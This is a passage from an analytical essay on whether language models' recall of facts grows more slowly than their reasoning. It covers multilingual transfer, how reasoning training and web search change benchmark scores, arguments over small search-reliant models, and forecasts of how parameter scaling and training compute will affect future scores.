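D_t is the number of tokens in the target language. The next three terms cover the languages that appeared with it most often in the training mixes, and D_other covers the rest. Each τ is a fitted weight for how much a token in another language helps. The full formula also gives less weight to repeated text. The formula explained 70% of the variation in a random set of held-out results when it included only text in the target language, and 98% when it also included the other languages.

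Languages also compete for space in the weights. In another set of experiments, the researchers gave each language the same amount of text and varied the number of languages, K. They modelled the loss in each language as:

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D_t^β

N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no increase in model size or data can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and doubling the number of languages raises it by about 8% (φ = 0.11). The last term is the loss due to limited data, and doubling the number of languages lowers it by about 3% (ψ = −0.04), because training on one language helps with the others.

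By this formula, covering four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% fewer tokens per language. Total compute rises by a factor of about 3.8, slightly less than training four separate models would take. The benefit of transfer between languages therefore barely outweighs the drawback of sharing the model's capacity.

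As in ECLeKTic, a shared script helped. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on two languages in equal parts with models trained on one. A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hurt. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for other pairs, so the languages in most pairs interfered with each other. They measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Languages with the same script are also more likely to share words, so the script itself may not be the cause.

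Competition between languages for space to store facts could be stronger than these results suggest. Loss depends mostly on common words and grammar, which related languages can share, whereas a rare fact takes up space each time a model stores it separately. At 2 bits per parameter, a million birth dates of 16 bits each would fill about 8 million parameters, or 96 million if the model stored a separate copy for each of twelve languages. ECLeKTic shows that models share some facts between languages but not others, so the real number probably lies between the two. A factual test on the ATLAS models, with the same facts in different numbers of languages, would help to measure it.

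### Whether reasoning training narrows the gap

If reasoning training helped models derive answers in any language but did little for recall, reasoning-trained models should have a small gap between languages on universal questions and a larger one on local facts. This table compares five open models on INCLUDE-2.0. The gaps are calculated from the scores Romanou and colleagues report, and a positive number means the model did better in English.

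| Model | Thinking | Gap on universal questions | Gap on well-documented local facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 10.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 4.0 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | Yes | 7.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Yes | 4.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 1.2 points | −2.1 points |

The results for the two Qwen models weakly support the prediction, and those for Gemma 4 contradict it. Gemma 4 has smaller gaps than Gemma 3 on both types of question, but Google may also have changed the pretraining data, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning training. Universal questions are also an imperfect stand-in for mathematics, since many test facts in biology or chemistry. The same mathematics problems posed in many languages would test derivation better.

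Romanou and colleagues tested Apertus-70B with and without thinking, which allows a closer comparison. On questions about local facts and rules, thinking raised its score in the original languages from 38.3% to 39.6% and lowered its score in English from 40.8% to 39.7%. The gap nearly disappeared, but almost half of the change came from the lower English score. Because these scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing, the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

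During DeepSeek-R1's training, the main stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning removed about 13% of the errors on both SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and its Chinese counterpart. This suggests that the stage helped about equally in English and Chinese, although much of the gain probably came from repairing damage done by earlier fine-tuning. Chinese makes up about 5% of Common Crawl, so the result may not extend to languages with much less text.

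The language a model thinks in might matter more for recall than whether it thinks. INCLUDE-2.0's instructions were in English and let models reason in any language, so its scores can't separate the two effects. In ECLeKTic, naming the language of the source article raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score by about 8 points. Thinking in Yoruba might similarly help a model recall a fact about a Yoruba festival, while thinking in English might work better for a physics problem written in Yoruba. Researchers could test this by keeping the question and the answer language the same and changing only the thinking language.

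## Closed-book scores when models can search

A model that can search the web can answer most short factual questions, even if it hasn't stored the facts. Harder search tests still separate strong models from weak ones, but scores on them depend heavily on planning and persistence. Researchers disagree about how much stored knowledge will matter as search improves. Experiments haven't settled this, mainly because larger models tend both to store more facts and to plan better.

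### The same models with and without search

Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools answer nearly all of SimpleQA Verified correctly. The question writers worked from web pages, so a page with the answer is usually easy to find.

OpenAI published only closed-book SimpleQA scores for its two gpt-oss models. It says that browsing tends to reduce hallucinations but doesn't say by how much. For harder exams, it gives scores with and without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised the smaller model's score from 10.9% to 17.3% and the larger model's from 14.9% to 19.0%, which cut the larger model's lead from 4.0 points to 1.7. On GPQA Diamond, where looking up facts isn't enough, the smaller model gained only 2.7 points and the larger 0.8. Search may not account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI also trained these models to run Python code.

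### Google's search and closed-book tests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the closed-book FACTS Parametric and on FACTS Search, a set of 1,884 questions that often require several facts. One question asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. A model has to identify the creator, find his films and compare their dates to reach the answer, *Grave of the Vampire*. All the models searched with Brave.

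| Model | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% | 4.7 |

Across the 15 models, closed-book scores ranged over 61 points and search scores over only 24. Grok 4 Fast beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test, although it answered only a quarter as many closed-book questions correctly. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.5, or about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro. Abstention explains some of the mismatch. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the closed-book questions, so it may know more than its score suggests.

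A search tool doesn't help much if a model can't combine what it finds. About half of the FACTS Search questions require two linked facts from Wikipedia. When Google was building the test, its Gemini models scored 30% on these questions without search and only 38% with it.

Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Search and 35% fewer on FACTS Parametric. On FACTS Search, wrong answers fell from 23.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, and declined questions fell from 12.6% to 4.4%. Gemini 3 Pro also ran slightly fewer searches, so it must have used them better or relied more on what it already knew.

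The choice of questions probably exaggerates how much faster search appears to be improving than recall. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Nearly a third of the remaining questions came from groups chosen because earlier Gemini models failed them even with search. This probably lowered the search score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a similar model. The closed-book questions were filtered with open-weight models instead.

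### What BrowseComp measures

OpenAI's BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers started with an answer and worked backwards to indirect clues. For example, one question asks for a learning institution based on clues that include a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony it held in 2003. Searching for those clues directly would return thousands of institutions. According to *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026), a question typically takes dozens of searches and page reads.

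*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a more controlled version of BrowseComp. It keeps 830 of the questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every model searches the same material. These results are for runs with the same search method.

| Model | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 1.9 | 13.4% |
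| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 23.9 | 34.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 2.2 | 24.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 18.4 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 70.1% |

The smaller gpt-oss model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort by 10 points, although it recalls far fewer facts. Persistent searching therefore made up for a lack of knowledge, though higher effort also means more thinking between searches. When both models ran at high effort, the larger one still led by 8 points and needed fewer searches, possibly because it knew more, planned better, or both.

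Models can also answer many BrowseComp questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports the share of questions that models answered correctly at least once in four attempts. Without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5%. With tools, they scored about 70% and 73%.

MiniMax M2.5's score is suspicious. It is twice DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, yet the model has 230 billion parameters, a seventh as many, so one would expect it to recall fewer obscure facts. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, logs and leaderboards, and MiniMax M2.5 may have learned some of them in training. The LiveBrowseComp paper gives more weight to broad general knowledge, which would let a model guess test answers it had never seen.

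To reduce the role of memory, they wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, an average of about 29 points below their BrowseComp scores. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the new ones don't seem to be harder in themselves. Memory therefore probably accounts for a substantial part of a model's BrowseComp score.

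Even the new questions need some stored knowledge. One refers to an agency whose acronym is also an English question word. A model that has learned about the World Health Organization can solve that clue immediately, while one that hasn't would have trouble choosing search terms.

### Where a search goes wrong

A model that answers by searching has to decide to search, write a query, find a useful page and read the answer from it.

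Whether a model should search depends on what it knows and what the search engine can find. *KbSD* (2026) describes four cases. If both memory and the retrieved text are reliable, the model should combine them. If only one is reliable, it should use that one, and if neither is, it should decline to answer. Models often search too much or too little. *AdaSearch* (2025) tested Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to search the web, and found that it searched on every question, including those it could answer from memory. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question on BrowseComp-Plus, even though its instructions told it to use the search tool.

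For a small model, searching too little does more harm than searching too much, which takes extra time. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B did substantially worse even when it answered from memory only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

A search can return a correct result and still mislead the model if the query was badly chosen. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) gives the example of a question about the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, the 7th Earl of Eglinton. A large model first searched for the earl's father, then for the father's mother, and reached the right answer. A small model began by searching for the earl's mother. The search correctly returned Anne Livingstone, but this led the model to the wrong side of the family.

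Good queries can still miss the right pages. Chen and colleagues used each full BrowseComp question as a query and measured what share of the documents needed to answer it appeared in the first five results. A standard keyword method found 1.2% of them, and a neural search model with 8 billion parameters found 14.5%. Switching from the keyword method to the neural model raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%.

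Reading is usually the easiest step. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to find the documents itself. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% with the documents provided and 10.4% when it had to search. The weaker model could read nearly as well as the stronger one but was much worse at searching.

Reading is harder in practice because useful pages arrive mixed with useless ones. *LiveBrowseComp* found that four models used less than a third of the relevant evidence they retrieved. That figure probably understates how well they read, because the paper counted evidence as used only if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds, and a model may not need every relevant page to answer a question.

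### The case for small models with good search

Some people in the industry think that facts belong in documents, which people can correct and update, and that a model mainly needs to reason and use tools. Such a model is usually called a "cognitive core", a phrase associated with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It would have perhaps a few billion parameters and lack most encyclopedic knowledge.

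Cai and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They split the work among three models. A planner broke each question into simpler ones, a searcher answered those from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and a third model wrote the final answer. They tested this setup on 3,869 questions from five tests, changing the size of the planner or the searcher and keeping everything else the same.

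| Planner | Searcher | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B, trained to search | 41.8% |

Replacing the small planner with one more than 160 times as large added 11 points, while the same change to the searcher added less than 3. The small searcher's main weakness was that it stopped searching too soon. It ran a second search in only 11 of 6,348 cases, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 40% of the time. After fine-tuning on successful searches, mostly to train it when to search again, the small searcher matched the large one.

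The large planner may have helped because it reasoned better or because it knew more. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter planner with a 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 56% to 70% on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine several facts. On PopQA, which asks for single facts, accuracy fell slightly, from 40% to 38%. The 32-billion-parameter planner must have stored many more facts, so these results suggest that better planning produced most of the gain. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 47% on PopQA, so a much larger store of knowledge may also help.

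Small models may also depend on a larger model inside the search tool. The neural search model in this experiment had 8 billion parameters, almost five times as many as the smallest model that used it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replacing an 8-billion-parameter search model with one of 0.6 billion cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 10.4% to 4.1%. The search engine may therefore need some of the capacity that a cognitive core saves.

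### The case for stored knowledge

Jackson and colleagues argue that models need stored knowledge to use tools well, because a model has to understand the context of a request, including any acronyms, before it can write a good query. A model that already knows the answer can also avoid a slow search. They support this with an example conversation rather than an experiment. They say internal knowledge will remain a key factor only until small models have enough knowledge and skill with tools to handle real work.

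*LiveBrowseComp* found that in more than half of the models' queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page it had retrieved. A good guess can save a model many searches. *Search, Do not Guess* reports that training Qwen3-1.7B on search records from Qwen3-32B raised its score only from 50.6 to 53.2, partly because the larger model's reasoning relied on facts the smaller one didn't have. Requiring the small model to search every time considerably narrowed the gap between the two models.

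Knowing an answer doesn't always protect a model from bad search results. LiveBrowseComp removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models averaged 26.1% on these questions with no search tool, but only 6.2% when they searched the altered collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models apparently abandoned many correct answers because they couldn't find support for them. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, because these scores count a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeded.

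A better test would change what a model knows without changing how well it reasons. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on many extra facts, perhaps using the study material that Lin and colleagues generated from Wikipedia, and train another copy on unrelated text of the same length. If both copies used the same search tool to answer questions that involve those facts, any difference in their scores would be good evidence of how much stored knowledge helps.

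### Cost, delay and offline use

Searching makes an answer slower and more expensive. In Chen and colleagues' tests, each search returned five extracts of up to 512 tokens. GPT-5 made almost 22 searches per question, so it had to process up to 56,000 tokens of search results. A closed-book test involves only a short question and a few words of answer. Many of the searches also have to run one after another because each depends on the previous results. Ordinary questions need far less searching. Models averaged between three and five searches on FACTS Search, and a typical SimpleQA question should need fewer.

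Some models have to work without an internet connection. The smaller gpt-oss model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, but it answered 91% of SimpleQA questions wrong without browsing. Instead of relying on facts stored in its weights, an offline model could search a copy of Wikipedia on the same computer, like the one Cai and colleagues used. But the search model would also take up memory, and the local copy would go out of date.

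### What closed-book scores are still useful for

At least one leading developer, DeepSeek-AI, still reports closed-book scores, and did so for its V4 and V4.1-Flash models in 2026. Independent testers such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis also still use these scores.

Closed-book tests remain the most direct way to measure what a model stored in pretraining. If the model could search, a score of nearly 100% on SimpleQA is almost no evidence of what its weights store. Developers who want to know whether a new data mix or a larger model improved recall therefore still need to turn search off.

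Closed-book scores are also a useful control for search tests. If a model can answer 40% of a test's questions without searching, its score with search is a poor measure of how well it finds new information. Closed-book tests can show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, which matters when it has to decide whether to search. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of their questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of just 26%. They suggest that such models may suit systems that pass difficult questions to a search tool.

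Closed-book accuracy is much less useful for choosing a model that will always have search. On the FACTS tests, GPT-5 scored 7 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro without search and 14 points above it with search.

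## What the two sources of progress imply for future rates

If recall depends mainly on model size, closed-book scores should rise about as fast as developers enlarge their models. Li's regression line implies gains of 5 to 8 points a year for models that double or triple in size each year. Scores on problems that a model can work out aren't limited by growth in model size and have risen much faster. But some recent models have gained far more recall than the line predicts, probably because their training data improved too.

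### A simple projection

The gain in closed-book accuracy can be written as:

gain = s × log₁₀ G + R

Here s is the gain in points for a tenfold increase in parameters, G is the factor by which total parameters grow, and R is any gain from better recall of facts already stored. With Li's slope of 15.9 and R set to zero, doubling a model's size adds 15.9 × 0.301, or 4.8 points. The result depends heavily on which questions the test asks:

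| Growth in total parameters | All of Li's questions | His most size-sensitive tier | His most obscure tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.8 points | 8.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 3 times | 7.6 points | 14.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 times | 15.9 points | 29.7 points | 2.2 points |

The projection makes several assumptions:

- The test has the same mix of easy and obscure facts as Li's.
- Closed models follow the same line as the open models he used to fit it.
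- Training text improves along with model size about as much as it has in released models, and a model of fixed size learns no more facts than before.
- Models neither search nor become more or less willing to guess.
- Scores stay on the straight part of the curve.

The last assumption must eventually fail, because the line reaches 100% at about 58 trillion parameters. If accuracy on the most obscure facts kept rising as slowly with model size as it does now, a model that large would still fail to recall most of them, so the real curve should flatten well before that point.

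R is probably a one-time gain. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts in WikiProfile and could recall 87% with thinking on, so perfect recall would add only about 11 points. Extra computation when answering also seems to help little. In three of the four pairs Li compared, OpenAI's "Pro" models, which he presumes rely on more post-training and longer thinking, scored only about 1 point higher than the standard versions. In the fourth, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.5 points higher, but differences in how often the models decline to answer could produce a gap of that size.

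### One model size, a year later

Suppose a developer releases a 30-billion-parameter model now and another of the same size in a year. If capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, it will double about 3.4 times (12 / 3.5) in that year. On reasoning tests, the new model should then match a current model with about 320 billion parameters (30 × 2^3.4).

Li's line gives 48% for a model with 30 billion parameters and 64% for one with 320 billion. A new 30-billion-parameter model would reason like an old one about ten times its size. If the doubling also applied to facts, the new model would score 16 points higher than an old model of the same size. Li's estimate of the actual trend at fixed size implies a gain of 1.6 points, and the top of his confidence interval implies 4.

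The first half of this example is less certain than it may sound. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) based the doubling on five benchmarks, and only MMLU mainly tests knowledge. They fitted the trend to the best model at each date, so a typical new model would gain less. They also compared every model with reference models trained on a trillion tokens, so a small model trained on far more text counts as "denser" even if its developer found no better method. Developers can't keep multiplying the text they use at the rate they did in 2023 and 2024, so the doubling may slow.

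Ho and colleagues took another approach to efficiency and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of general capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, but estimates from different model families ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50. Small models are clearly getting better at reasoning, but nobody knows the rate precisely.

### Testing the projection on recent models

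DeepSeek-V4's two sizes, Pro and Flash, were trained on similar amounts of text, so comparing them shows how SimpleQA Verified scores rise with parameter count. Before post-training, Pro scored 25 points more than Flash with 5.6 times as many parameters, or about 33 points for a tenfold increase. This slope is twice Li's overall slope and close to the slope for his most size-sensitive tier.

Pro also has 2.4 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.2, so at 33 points for a tenfold increase it should have scored about 13 points more. It scored 27 points more. The other 14 points must come from something besides size, most likely better data and longer training. DeepSeek-AI therefore improved scores at fixed size by much more than Li's average.

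The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose 28 points in ten months. To produce that gain, models would have had to become 58 times as large at Li's overall slope, or 7 times as large at the slope from DeepSeek-V4. Even sevenfold growth would be very rapid for ten months, so better data, better recall and the way the questions were chosen probably all contributed.

The projection is therefore better read as an estimate of the gain from size alone. Size has accounted for nearly all of the average open model's gain, but a developer with a better data mix can exceed the projection by a wide margin, at least for one generation.

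### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Developers don't always make their models larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, both well below GPT-4. The GPT-4o estimate could be off by a factor of two. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4 on most exams but lower on Li's questions (65.4% compared with 68.6%). Knowledge of obscure facts seems to have fallen slightly as general capability rose.

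In 2025, OpenAI again broke its pattern of scaling up pretraining. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times the scale of the one before, and continuing the trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI instead put its effort into post-training a smaller model.

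Before late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning training then let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. These are round numbers chosen to show the scale, and the saving varies by benchmark.

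OpenAI could in principle have applied the same training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and post-training data to do so, and that competition from Anthropic made it reluctant to wait.

This saving applies to overall performance on tests that respond to reasoning training. If a developer cuts pretraining compute by a factor of ten and divides the cut evenly between parameters and tokens, the model will have about a third as many parameters. Its projected score on Li's questions would then be 8 points lower. The developer could therefore release a model that performs better overall but knows fewer facts.

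Post-training can't keep growing at its early pace. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling post-training spending adds only $4 million. Once the two cost the same, tripling post-training spending doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last not much more than another year, after which developers would have to expand their whole training budgets again. It therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

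### Evidence from 2026 on larger models

The clearest evidence of renewed growth in model size comes from open models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that has 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active. A year later, *Kimi K3* (2026) described its successor, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters and was the largest open model at the time. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* gives its active parameters as 104 billion.

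The projection gives a gain of 7 points on Li's questions for a 2.8-fold increase in parameters. Yicai Global also reports that K3's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times K2's. If that helped with facts as much as another 2.5-fold increase in parameters, the gain would be 13 points. Testing both models on the same obscure questions, with the same instruction to guess, would show which figure is closer.

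The evidence for closed models is indirect. With thinking off, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored 68–72% on Li's questions and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Li takes the jump as a sign that GPT-5.5 is a much larger model. The line would put it at least four times the size of GPT-5.4, but he has accepted that the line can't reliably measure closed models. Better data could also produce the same jump.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which doesn't reveal how much each contributed. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A larger model would explain the higher price, but so would a higher profit margin. The difference in cost per finished task may be smaller, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra took 24 turns per task in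 a test of professional work, compared with 45 for Sol.

Serving costs may restrict total parameters less than they used to. Vladimir Nesov points out in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the cost of each token depends mostly on active parameters and the length of the text being processed. The main limit on total parameters is that they have to fit in the memory of a few linked racks of chips, and newer racks have much more memory. This should favour recall, which follows total parameters more closely than active ones. Nesov estimates that the largest practical models could grow from 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028, while active parameters grow only from 1.3 to 7.9 trillion.

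The projected 24-fold increase in total size would add 22 points in two years, but it would also push Li's line above 100%. The projection depends on unreleased hardware and a long chain of assumptions about how companies will use it, so it is best treated as one commentator's view of what may be technically possible.

Data may run short before hardware does. Nesov expects the 2028 model to have about 4.5 times less text than is ideal for its size, so developers would have to repeat text. Repetition adds no new facts, but it might help models learn rare ones, since models in the storage experiments learned far more from 1,000 exposures than from 100. However, a few extra passes would still leave most rare facts far below 100 exposures.

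Compute for both stages of training could also become scarcer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Their compute has grown faster than the total supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the supply, the growth of their compute will depend on how quickly the industry can build more chips and data centres.

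### The case for a single general factor

Forecasting knowledge and reasoning scores separately may be unnecessary if one underlying ability drives both. Ho and colleagues fitted their S-curve, which gives each AI model a single capability number, to 1,324 scores from 179 models. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. If one number accounts for so much of the variation, knowledge and reasoning might advance together.

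However, even if a single factor makes scores on two benchmarks perfectly related across models, the scores can rise at very different rates. Suppose capability rises by 0.55, the average yearly gain among leading models, from a point where both benchmarks stand at 50%. A benchmark with a slope of 1 rises to 63%, and one with a slope of 3 rises to 84%.

If a single factor determines scores and all the slopes are positive, the more capable of two models should score higher on every benchmark. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini break this rule. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a capability of 2.09 and o3-mini, at its high setting, 2.29, yet GPT-4.5 answered about four times as many SimpleQA questions correctly. No positive slope and difficulty can reproduce that order, so a model of AI progress needs at least one more number to describe recall.

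Correlations across released models tend to hide this second number, because a developer with more money usually buys more pretraining, better data and more reinforcement learning at once, and all its scores rise. The correlations can't show what would happen if the developer expanded only one of these. Models that come close to that case, such as GPT-4.5, are rare and have little influence on a statistical fit.

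Ho and colleagues say that their benchmark set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a factor that predicts most of its scores may describe recall poorly. They also cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

Leading models still differ in this way. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* scores GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled and regularly updated version of the same method. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. These gaps are small, though, and two models with nearly equal overall scores will usually be close on most tests.

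### Whether progress sped up with reasoning models

If reasoning training is a separate source of progress, scores should have started to rise faster when developers adopted it in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures. One comes from the organisation METR, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person.

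| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Length of tasks that models can complete | Yes |
| Mathematics index | MATH, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and other contests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no external tools | No sign of it |

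For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a cutoff date and checked how well they predicted the next six months. It then added the next result and repeated the test. On the three measures where progress sped up, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

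Epoch AI estimated earlier that the ECI grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and that growth in METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues also found that capability rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024, but that date falls several months before reasoning models became common. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method also falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

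Epoch AI cautions that developers were also letting models use more computation per answer at the time, so the faster trend doesn't show the effect of reasoning training alone. The WeirdML result could mean that the gains are limited to the kinds of task developers train models on, but that series has only about a year of data before reasoning models.

None of the four measures isolates recall. The three that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reward correct ones. Researchers could run the same test on factual recall by asking old and new models the same set of obscure questions and telling all of them to guess. If recall sped up as much as mathematics did in late 2024, that would be strong evidence against a separate, slower source of progress.

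### FrontierMath Tier 4

The hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, shows how fast scores on derivable problems can rise. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at the July 2025 launch at about 5%. OpenAI's results for a corrected version of the test, reprinted by Vellum, show how much higher the leading models of 2026 score:

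| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected version |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The best score rose from about 5% to nearly 98% in fourteen months, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by roughly 760. On AA-Omniscience, the odds rose by a factor of 3.2 in ten months. At that pace, they would rise by a factor of 5 in fourteen months.

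The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain a gap between 5 and 760. Epoch AI corrected faulty problems between the two dates, and a model can't solve a problem whose official answer is wrong. The set is also very small. The scores in the table match 30, 36 and 40 correct answers out of 41, so each problem is worth about 2.4 points. Models also tend to start solving problems of similar difficulty at about the same time, which makes the rise steeper than on a test that mixes common and obscure facts.

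Reasoning training may not have produced the whole gain on FrontierMath. The latest models may also be much larger than the earliest, and pretraining helped GPT-4.5 on the AIME as well as on SimpleQA. This suggests that problems whose answers can be derived can benefit from every kind of improvement, while recall of obscure facts benefits mainly from larger models and better data.

### Forecasts and what would refute them

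**Common exam facts.** The best scores on tests like MMLU should hardly change, because faulty questions keep scores below about 94% and leading models are already close to that limit. Small models should continue to catch up, since MMLU scores at a fixed size have been rising by about 7 points a year. That forecast would be wrong if new models with around 10 billion parameters stopped improving on history, law and psychology while still well behind the leaders.

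**Long-tail facts.** If the largest models double or triple in total size each year and nothing else changes, their scores should rise by 5 to 8 points a year on a mix of questions like Li's. On SimpleQA Verified, the DeepSeek-V4 slope implies a rise of 10 to 16 points a year until scores near the ceiling. Models of a fixed size should gain at most about 4 points a year on Li's mix. If typical 30-billion-parameter models gained 10 points in a year on new questions, without search and with the same willingness to guess, storage would not be the limit that Li describes. One unusually good model would not be enough to show this, because DeepSeek-AI has already produced a jump of that kind. The role of size would be in doubt if a model five times as large as another, trained on the same text, did not recall more obscure facts than the smaller one.

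Scores on expert exams that mix knowledge and reasoning, such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, should rise quickly while most errors come from faulty reasoning, then slow down once most come from missing facts. GPQA has few questions left that could test this, so the knowledge and reasoning halves of Artificial Analysis's version of Humanity's Last Exam would make a better test. The forecast would be wrong if models of a fixed size improved equally fast on both halves. The result would be hard to interpret, though, if the "knowledge" questions also needed much reasoning.

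Scores on new sets of derivable problems should keep rising quickly as long as developers keep expanding reasoning training and a program can check the answers. They should slow if post-training has become too expensive to keep multiplying, unless pretraining grows faster to compensate. This forecast would be wrong if another tenfold increase in reasoning training barely improved scores on new, unsaturated problems. Reasoning training would not be the main source of progress if a much larger model without it matched the best reasoning models on the same problems. One such model, GPT-4.5, scored far below them on the AIME in 2025.
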